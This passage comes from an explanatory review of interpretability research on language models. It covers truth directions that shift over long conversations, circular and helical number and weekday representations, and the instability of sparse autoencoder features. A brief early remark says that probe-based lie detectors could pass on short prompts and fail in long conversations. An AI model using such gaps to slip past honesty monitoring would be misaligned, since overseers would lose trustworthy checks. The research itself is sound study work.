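A consciousness conversation in which Gemma wrote its own replies had a similar effect, so the result did not depend on replaying someone else's words. The change was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and small in the 4-billion-parameter version. Qwen3 14B also flipped on opposite day, but the team couldn't test it further because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly to begin with.

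Two further comparisons suggest that the role the model plays matters more than the topic. When two speakers argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. When the model wrote a science fiction story at a user's request, the margin moved much less, even if the story was about a language model becoming conscious.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing, and they prefer this description to saying that its beliefs have changed. They warn that a lie detector built on such a direction could work on short prompts and fail in a long conversation. However, they tested only a few conversations, and they read the direction after the model had answered, so they could not show that it influences the answer.

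### Did the direction change, or the judgement?

These results could mean that the direction changes meaning, so that the same projection onto it stands for "true" early in the conversation and "false" later. Alternatively, the direction may be stable, and the model may place different content on its "true" side later in the conversation.

The general questions favour the second interpretation. If the direction had reversed, answers about basic science would have flipped along with those about chakras. The team chose the layer partly because the direction worked on general questions there, but the pattern was much the same across the later layers. The model's answers also changed along with the direction's readings. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a shift in belief as a change in what a model says or does after more context, and by that definition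 Gemma's beliefs about chakras shifted. On this interpretation, the direction was stable but had the wrong label. It would stand for something like "what the current speaker would assert", which matches the facts only when the speaker is reliable.

Earlier work on shorter texts supports the same conclusion. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, fitted truth directions on statements without context and then added premises before the statements. With one such probe on Llama 2 7B, the average probability that a statement was true rose from 0.50 to 0.78 when the premises supported it and fell to 0.24 when they contradicted it, as it should if the probe measures the model's judgement well. But unrelated premises, and even random characters, changed the probe's output about as much as relevant premises did, so the direction also responded to things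 unrelated to truth.

The best evidence for a change of meaning comes from Lampinen and colleagues, who steered Gemma just before it answered. Their vector made "yes" more likely when there was no prior conversation, but less likely on questions about chakras after the chakras conversation. After the consciousness conversation, it worked as intended. They had fitted this vector at a different token from the direction that flipped, so the reversal doesn't establish what happened to the original direction. The effect of steering can also depend on the initial activation, as the neuron example shows.

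A first check is to create known differences late in a conversation and see whether the original direction still detects them. *Don't Ask* (2026) did this for four states, including wellbeing and focus, in eight models. The readings drifted over ten turns, but when the researchers instructed the models to adopt opposite states, the probes still distinguished those states on turns 2 to 10. The separation had the right sign in all 32 combinations of model and state, and was statistically significant in 31. In this case, the directions evidently still worked despite the drift.

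For factuality, one would also need a measure of what the model treats as true that depends neither on the direction nor on a direct yes-or-no answer. Researchers could test the model's inferences instead, using pairs of statements in which the first supports the second. Before and after the chakras conversation, they would move the activation of the first statement along the original direction and record how the model's answer about the second changes. Schouten and colleagues did something close to this in short prompts. Making a premise "less true" lowered the probability of the statements it supported by around ten percentage points, but they read that probability from the direction they had used for the intervention, not from the model's answers.

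If the direction is stable, the same push should have a similar effect at both points in the conversation, even though the first statement now starts on the other side. If its meaning has changed, the effect should vanish or reverse, while a direction refitted late in the conversation should work. Testing pairs about basic science at the same two points would show whether the change is limited to the topic or long conversations weaken the direction in general. Repeating the test at several strengths would help rule out the activation's starting point as the only reason a push fails.

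## Which concepts are not stored as single directions?

The tests on Gemma's factuality direction depend on one direction being able to represent the concept. A single direction can't represent the day of the week, and researchers have found similar cases in numbers, dates and positions in a line of text. Some of these cases count only against the claim that one direction is enough for each feature. Others would be a more serious problem, because they would count against linearity in Olah's mathematical sense, which requires features to add and scale.

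### Days of the week in a circle

Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal steps of 51.4 degrees around a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees and Saturday at 257.1. Adding three days to Saturday means rotating three more steps, or 154.3 degrees, to reach 411.4. This is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, which is the position of Tuesday, the correct day.

If the days of the week were stored along a single direction, Monday could be 0 and Sunday 6. Saturday plus three would then be 8, which isn't a day, so the model would need another step to subtract 7 whenever the total exceeded 6. Sunday and Monday would also be further apart than any other pair, although they are consecutive days. On a circle, the offset for "one day later" changes with the starting day, unlike the offset for "plural", which is constant for many nouns. For a circle of radius 1 with Monday at (1, 0), the step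 from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78) and the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87).

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes.

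A group of several directions could still be several separate features. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation splits it into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction. Real activations meet this definition only to a degree, so Engels and colleagues rank groups by how closely they meet it. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

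To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. The researchers then changed the activation on the day token, moving it to another day's place on the circle and setting the rest of the activation to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

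They also tried points inside and outside the circle. In Mistral, the answer depended on the angle, as it should if a longer vector means the same day more strongly. The circle therefore refutes the strong version of the hypothesis, but seems to keep scaling intact. (GPT-2 has the circles too, yet it answered only 8 of the 49 day questions, so having a circle doesn't mean being able to calculate with it.)

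### A ring or seven points?

Olah suggested in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that a model placing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some evidence for a continuous feature rather than a set of separate ones. Engels and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the test with clock times in Llama 3.1 8B. The time moved a day's activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push off the ring, along the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to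 two hours.

Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps between days either. The activation mostly stayed on one day's side and moved towards the centre. In nearly 33,000 excerpts of web text, the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shared shift, seven clusters remained.

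In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) saw the model's output change smoothly as they steered around the ring. Gupta and colleagues attribute the smoothness to steering at a layer close to the output. When they steered at layer 2 instead, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days.

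The weekday ring looks more like seven overlapping directions in a plane, similar to the pentagon in the toy models, than like a continuous circle. But there are only seven days to represent, so this is weak evidence about continuous concepts such as colour. The weekday names among the possible next tokens also cause part of the step-like pattern.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the activation on the token for a number a is close to

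C × (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100))

where C is a matrix with one column for each of the nine amounts. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, like a coiled spring, and this generalised helix combines a line with four circles. On the circle of period 10, the numbers 27 and 37 share a point because they have the same last digit. The line and the circle of period 100 tell them apart. The circle of period 2 only separates even numbers from odd ones, which needs no more than a single direction.

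To test the fit, they ran a model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the fitted helix for the right one, and measured the rise in the right answer's score. For comparison, they inserted the real activation, or only its first nine principal components. The table gives the best layer for each task in GPT-J:

| Task | Whole activation | Nine principal components | Helix |
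|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovered most of the effect and did better than the same number of principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. In the last three tasks, the principal components did better than the helix, so GPT-J probably stores something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

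According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds by rotation. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b, and later layers convert that into an answer. This takes nonlinear work, because on each circle

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

and no weighted sum of stored amounts equals their product. The same was true of disc colour in Othello-GPT.

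The model still stores the number a as a sum of nine vectors in varying amounts, so one can describe it as storing the number nonlinearly or as storing nine unusual features, such as cos(2πa/10), linearly. These experiments swap one number for another, so they don't show whether lengthening the whole vector would make it represent the same number more strongly or a different number.

### Does the model rotate around the week?

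Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B also uses its number system for calendar arithmetic. The model represents days and months as circles but doesn't add by rotating around them. When asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February.

They showed this by copying part of the activation at the last token from one prompt into another. When the part came from "6 + 8 =" and went into a question about months, the model answered "February". These edits worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14. Over 60% of the edits in this direction gave the expected sum, if answers exactly 100 too high are counted as correct, and none gave a month. The researchers could explain the extra 100 only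 tentatively. Llama often had the right sum even when it named the wrong month. For questions like "twenty months after October", 63% of the edits produced the correct total, which is 30 in this example.

Feucht and colleagues traced the sum to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. These neurons use circles whose periods suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 7 or 12. A circle for the answer appears at the last token only around layers 22 to 25.

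This is compatible with the edits by Engels and colleagues, which were made before the model had started to add and changed the day it would add to. The circle represents which day the question is about. A model could use a circle as in the Saturday example, but the shape alone doesn't show that it does.

### Onions: storing information in size

The clearest violation of linearity comes from much smaller networks. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to memorise a sequence of tokens and repeat it. A GRU is an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and stores what it has read in a single vector. GRUs whose vectors had only 48 or 64 entries recorded each token's position in the size of its contribution to the vector, rather than in its direction.

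A simplified version needs one direction and two tokens, A = +1 and B = −1. The network stores 10 times the first token plus the second:

| Sequence | Stored value |
|---|---|
| A, A | 11 |
| A, B | 9 |
| B, A | −9 |
| B, B | −11 |

If a network stores two tokens, each A or B, as one number, the first token might add 10 for A or −10 for B, and the second 1 for A or −1 for B. The sign of the sum then gives the first token. But no linear probe can read the second token from the sum, because a second token of A gives 11 or −9 while B gives 9 or −11, and no threshold separates these pairs. The network must first subtract the first token's contribution, which leaves +1 or −1. Csordás and colleagues compare this layered encoding to an onion.

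This code breaks the rule about scaling, because multiplying the vector for "A in second place" by 10 gives "A in first place" rather than a stronger version of "A in second place".

GRUs with 128 or more hidden-state entries gave each position its own subspace, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts, although they may also use onion-like mechanisms. Having too few dimensions therefore seems to be part of the cause of onion representations. Language models also have too few dimensions, but most of their features are absent from most texts, which is why superposition works. In the copying task, by contrast, every position always holds a token. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists onion representations only for GRUs, which shows that a network can learn such a code but not that transformers do.

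### Why would a model bend a line?

A year or a temperature could in principle be an amount along one direction. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain why a model might store it along a curve instead. They write an activation as

ρ_1 v_1(z_1) + ρ_2 v_2(z_2) + …

where ρ_i is how strongly feature i is present, z_i is its value, such as the year, and v_i(z_i) is a vector of length 1 that changes with the value. As z_i varies, v_i traces out a feature manifold. An ordinary direction is the special case in which v_i never changes. Addition and scaling both survive.

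The next layer can read more from a curve than from a straight line. Let z run from 0 for the year 1900 to 1 for 2000. If the model stores only z along a direction, a dot product can rise or fall steadily with the year, but can't pick out the middle of the century. If it stores (1, z, z²), the dot product with (0, 4, −4) is 4z(1 − z), which is 1 in 1950 and 0 at both ends. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lie along a winding curve, and their order along it matches the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99.

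In the Anthropic study *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) show that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses such curves to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to predict where each line ends, though it sees only tokens, not individual characters. If a line can hold 50 characters and already has 42, there is room for a space and "tin" but not for a space and "aluminum".

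When researchers averaged a model's activations for each count of characters so far, from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe after the first layer explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, so the probe alone would have suggested a single "character count direction". Removing the six dimensions damaged the model's predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break, and replacing the count within them changed whether the model broke the line.

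A curve also helps the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head matches tokens by a dot product. If count and width were amounts along single directions, this dot product would be proportional to count × width, which is largest for long lines whether or not they are nearly full. On a suitable curve, two points have their largest dot product when they coincide. Some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku rotate one curve so that the points line up when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the number remaining. The model stores this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly orthogonal subspaces, where a linear boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

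### Steering along a curve

If a model represents values along a curve, moving an activation in a straight line from one value to another takes it off the curve, just as the midpoint between two days on a circle lies inside the circle. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of this in Llama 3.2 1B in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its probabilities for the next one roughly matched that distribution, so the researchers could read its estimates of the mean and spread from its output.

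Activations for distributions with means between 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100 formed a curve. A probe that separated a mean of 300 from 350 worked less and less well on pairs further along the curve. Adding part of the difference of means between the 700 and 300 groups, to move the model's estimate from 300 to 500, raised the estimated mean as intended but made the estimated standard deviation much too large. Following the curve through the intermediate groups kept the standard deviation close to 100. Some side effects of ordinary steering vectors may also come from moving activations off a curve.

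They steered at the last layer, where smooth behaviour was misleading for weekdays. For numbers, however, the intermediate values are real, since lists with a mean of 500 produce activations on that part of the curve. The bigger limitation is that the study covers only numbers.

Sarfati and colleagues could not rebuild the activations for every combination of mean and spread by adding a point on the curve for means to a point on the curve for spreads. If mean and spread are two features, they don't combine by addition. Treating them as one two-dimensional feature would preserve the rule that features add, but the rule would be untestable if any pair that fails to add could be merged this way.

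It is also unclear how many concepts are stored along curves. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call such curves ubiquitous and show examples for age, temperature and colour in Llama 3.1 8B, but they chose concepts that vary smoothly. Engels and colleagues searched without choosing concepts first and found few interpretable shapes. They don't know whether that is because of their method or because such features are rare.

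### Who bit whom?

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three concepts, so they would have the same activation if an activation were just the sum of one vector per concept. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) proposes that models instead bind each concept (the filler) to its place in the sentence (the role), using an older idea called tensor product representations.

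The tensor product of two vectors is a table of all the products of their entries. Let dog = (1, 0) and man = (0, 1), and let the roles be subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, and writing each table row by row, the two sentences become

dog ⊗ subject + man ⊗ object = (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)

man ⊗ subject + dog ⊗ object = (0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

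Multiplying the table by the subject vector gives (1, 0), or "dog", as the subject of the first sentence and (0, 1), or "man", as the subject of the second.

This explains why a linear probe can find the filler of a role, because finding it is a linear operation. It also explains the constant offset behind word arithmetic. If two sentences differ only in their subject, subtracting one representation from the other cancels everything else, and the difference is the same for any other pair of sentences with the same change of subject.

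Zhang and McCoy fitted such representations to sentences of the form "the chef will see the linguist", using 77 occupations and 5 verbs. The fits explained over 90% of the variance in three embedding models and over 60% in three language models, including Qwen3-8B. However, the sentences all follow one template, and the researchers specified the roles themselves. A good fit also doesn't establish that a model builds "dog as subject" from shared parts. Every such representation is also a sum of fixed vectors, one for each pair of word and role, and a model that had memorised a direction for each pair would fit at least as well. The stronger argument for shared parts is that a separate direction for every word in every grammatical position would require a huge number of directions.

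Either way, addition survives. What fails is the idea of a single "dog" direction that is the same whatever the dog is doing.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) found usable directions even for hierarchical concepts in four Llama and Qwen models. In one such hierarchy, Tokyo is in Japan, Japan is in Eastern Asia and Eastern Asia is in Asia. They estimated a linear map from the activation for "Tokyo" to the later activation for "Japan", then approximately inverted it to get a direction for "part of Japan". For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

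Across five domains, from places to organisms, these directions identified the correct parent 75% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 55% for an ordinary linear classifier. With the parent labels shuffled, accuracy fell below 2% in every model. Subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's, for example to move Paris from France to Germany, made the new parent more likely than the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size. Steering was much weaker for research topics. It was also much weaker in Qwen3 14B, where it worked in only 12% to 55% of cases, depending on the domain. All these figures cover only facts that the models already answered correctly.

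For each domain, the information that affected the models' answers lay in a fairly small subspace. A whole hierarchy therefore takes up several dimensions, though each category in it can still have its own direction.

### Can many directions cover a curve?

One could argue that enough directions will cover any curve. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten learned features cover the character count, with one active at roughly 35 to 55 characters, the next at 45 to 65, and so on. Together, the ten features closely reconstruct the curve for all 150 counts, with two or three active at a time. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling, in contrast to a small, fixed group of directions that spans the curve's whole subspace.

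Representing a circle involves a trade-off between using few directions and having few active at once. Four directions, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point exactly, but usually two are active and none represents a particular value. If only one direction can be active at a time, keeping the error below 5% of the radius takes 63 directions, each covering a narrow range. The sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) favours these narrow directions, just as it can favour a single "happy cat" direction. In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two solutions. Some stretches of a curve were split more finely than necessary, while on other stretches several SAE features duplicated each other.

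Looking for directions therefore still works when a concept is tiled, but the claim that each direction is a basic unit is weaker. A label such as "35 to 55 characters" doesn't show that the SAE feature is part of a scale. Clamping one tile at a high value pushes the activation in a straight line off the curve, which may be one reason why steering with single SAE features often works badly. Researchers also have to work out which tiles belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE features with similar directions, but because that is not always enough to reveal a curve, Bhalla and colleagues looked for features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other.

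Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces and interactions a "complexity tax" that a description in terms of curves can reduce. But they could fit a curve to the character count because they already knew what the model was counting. For a concept with no known scale, a researcher may be able to find only the tiles.

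## Would another dictionary give different units?

How a sparse autoencoder divides a curve depends on the size of its dictionary and the strength of its sparsity penalty. The same may be true of ordinary concepts. If directions are the model's own units, dictionaries of different sizes or from different training runs should largely agree on them, but often they don't. A better method would help if the model has one correct list of directions that sparse autoencoders fail to recover, but there may be no such list.

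### Finer features and missing concepts

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest had one SAE feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of features for earthquakes that resembled nothing in the smallest.

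Even the largest dictionary had no feature for many concepts, including about 40% of London's boroughs. To check whether a concept had its own SAE feature, the team gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet described these features, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept.

Whether a concept gets a feature depends largely on how common it is. The team studied chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. A concept had an even chance of having its own SAE feature when its frequency in the training text was slightly below

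1 / (number of live SAE features)

For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live features, this threshold is a little less than one mention per 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues speculate that a dictionary learns concepts in order of frequency, starting with the most common, which would explain the threshold. By Zipf's law, a regularity found in many kinds of data, the nth most common item is roughly 1/n times as frequent as the first, so the rarest concept in a dictionary of N features should have a frequency roughly proportional to 1/N.

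The threshold implies that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. If an autoencoder also needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the dictionary. The computing power needed for training is proportional to the number of features times the amount of data, so it grows with the square of the dictionary's size. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would then take about 7,000 times as much computing power, assuming the same share of features stays live. Templeton and colleagues expect that finding every feature in every layer would take more computing power than training Sonnet did.

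A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The gaps show that the dictionary is incomplete, but there could still be a single correct list of units that is very long. Splitting is harder to reconcile with such a list, because it is unclear whether the list should contain the single San Francisco feature or the eleven finer ones.

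### Does a larger dictionary add anything new?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further. They compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 SAE features for one layer of GPT-2, and two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

Copying a larger dictionary's features one at a time into a smaller one tests what the larger one adds. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries new information. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had the information and now counts it twice. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, and such features tended to improve the reconstruction. One of them was for the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's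 squared error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger dictionary. The error also fell with every increase in size, from 2.72 for the smallest dictionary to 1.14 for the largest, so the list of features never looked complete.

Other features in the larger dictionaries overlapped with several features of a smaller one, as if training had merged those features into one. To split such features into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. It had 2,304 directions and used about four of them to reconstruct each original direction. A feature for Albert Einstein was split into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options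 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so much of the "Einstein" direction may not be a mixture of smaller parts. A model might also place Einstein's direction near the one for scientists because the two often occur together, as in the toy models, without building one from the other. The experiment shows that a larger dictionary's features are often not the smallest meaningful pieces, but not that the model uses the smaller pieces. Since the sparsity penalty rewards merged features such as "happy cat" even when the underlying concepts are separate, the merging could be a fault of the method.

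### The same data with a different random start

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which a neural network starts training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in their seed. Each had 32,768 SAE features and was trained on the output of the same feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize their average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

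By this test, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1, but the feature's similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Any single run therefore misses some meaningful features that another run would find.

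These percentages depend on how the autoencoder is trained. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. The overlap was also greater for autoencoders with the kind of sparsity penalty used on Claude 3 Sonnet than for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest activations for each token. Earlier studies of GPT-2, with smaller dictionaries and the older penalty, had found that runs shared over 90% of their features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the training problem's many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. If they are right, one of these solutions could still be the correct one.

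Agreement between dictionaries can also be misleading. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. When features match across the collection's dictionaries for neighbouring layers, the shared seed may be part of the reason.

### Unstable features in stable subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that don't reappear. They estimated how likely each SAE feature was to have a similar counterpart in another training run, across several models, layers, dictionary sizes and types of autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. Unstable ones mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording, and each had little effect by itself. But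 the unstable features reflected low-dimensional structure that recurred from run to run.

For example, suppose a concept takes up a whole plane. One run covers the plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild every point in the plane by adding nonnegative amounts of its directions. But each direction is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other set, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by Paulo and Belrose's test the two runs share none of these features.

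In such a case, the plane the method finds is real and reproducible, but the choice of directions within it is arbitrary, so no set of directions is the correct one. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated this in an artificial model where they knew the true features, some of which had several dimensions. This is the most direct evidence against a unique list of directions for the unstable part of a dictionary. The stable features are better candidates for units, especially since Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by more runs had better descriptions on average.

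Two dictionaries that perform equally well need not contain the same features, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes.

### Absorption: when "short" doesn't start with S

If a feature for words starting with S is active on "snake" and "sun", one would expect it to be active on "short" too. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, show why training can switch it off. Suppose that the model stores "starts with S" as (1, 0) and everything else about the word "short" as (0, 1), so that the activation for "short" is (1, 1). One dictionary uses these two directions. Another keeps the first but replaces the second with a mixture of both, (0.71, 0.71):

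| Word | Activation | Separate directions | With the mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| snake | (1, 0) | "starts with S" at 1, penalty λ | "starts with S" at 1, penalty λ |
| short | (1, 1) | both features at 1, penalty 2λ | only the mixed feature, at 1.41, penalty 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries rebuild both words perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it. Its "short" feature has absorbed "starts with S". This works because "short" always starts with S. If "short" could occur without the S, the mixed direction could not rebuild it. In a small simulation with four known features, an autoencoder recovered all four when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one of them occurred only with another.

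The same thing happened in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE feature in the third layer looked like a good detector of words starting with S, but it was inactive on " short", where a feature for the word "short" was active. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first feature's similarity. But it was active about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction.

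Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the word's first letter. Ablating the "short" feature affected the answer far more than ablating any other feature. After they removed the part of its direction along the probe, ablating the rest had no significant effect. So the model was still using the probe's direction to identify the S, even though the dictionary had assigned this information to a different feature.

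Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Splitting can be harmless by comparison. One dictionary had separate features for words starting with "L" and "l", but together they still covered the concept. With absorption, a feature misses some cases of its concept, and which ones it misses looks arbitrary. The "capital E" part of the Einstein feature may also have come from absorption.

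Absorption is the clearest evidence that the method is flawed. In the simulation, the correct features are known and each one is a direction, but the autoencoder still fails to recover them correctly. An absorbed feature can also be stable across seeds because the mixed direction lowers the sparsity penalty in every run, so agreement between runs does not prove that a direction is correct.

### Can better autoencoders recover the right directions?

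Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared newer designs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 SAE features, enough for one per direction.

When all the true features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a variant that fixes only the average number of active features over a batch, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered just 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost exclusively the most common ones. This matches the frequency threshold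 in Claude 3 Sonnet.

The training objective therefore matters a great deal, and good reconstruction is little evidence that the directions are correct. But it is too early to recommend TopK for every purpose, because Paulo and Belrose found it less stable across seeds on real models.

One of the three weaker designs was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes at once. The smallest must reconstruct activations on its own. Since it has no room for a "short" feature, its feature for "starts with S" should stay active on "short". In the artificial test, nesting recovered slightly more of the moderately common features but lost some of the most common. The test was unfair to nesting, however, because the artificial features were independent and had no hierarchy that could cause absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) also builds a hierarchy into the dictionary, and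 uses first-letter tasks like Chanin's to measure absorption and splitting.

### Would a random network pass the same tests?

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much it counts in a dictionary's favour that its features make sense to people. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of the original and the randomised models. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the team scored the descriptions in the usual way.

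In the larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control where each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the procedure doesn't give high scores to pure noise.

A likely reason is that the text already has the structure that the autoencoder is designed to find. Suppose each embedding is a sum of a few directions, written Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists their amounts. A random matrix W turns this into WDz, a sum of new directions in the same amounts. An autoencoder trained on the random network could therefore recover real properties of the text, even though the network has learned nothing.

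The scores did not reflect one difference between the networks. In the random networks, SAE features responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas in the trained networks they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores are not enough evidence of learned computation, but they don't claim that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models. Their result doesn't settle whether a correct list exists, but it removes one reason to think that a given dictionary is that list. The addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which depends on what a function does, is better evidence of learned computation than a high average score.

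Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model, Gemma 2 2B, but fixed the dictionary's directions at random values. One such autoencoder explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% after normal training. Using the single best feature to detect a concept gave 70% accuracy with either random or trained directions. The dictionary had 73,728 features, so some would match a concept by chance.

In another version, training could adjust each direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting value stayed at or above 0.8. This version scored close to normal training on every measure, including 0.88 against 0.90 for the quality of descriptions. However, the limit still leaves room to learn a good deal, because a direction can be 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it. The completely random dictionary is a cleaner comparison, and it was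 clearly worse at reconstruction and at changing single facts in the model's answers. Training does improve the dictionary, but the usual benchmarks are poor at measuring how much.

### What the dictionary leaves unexplained

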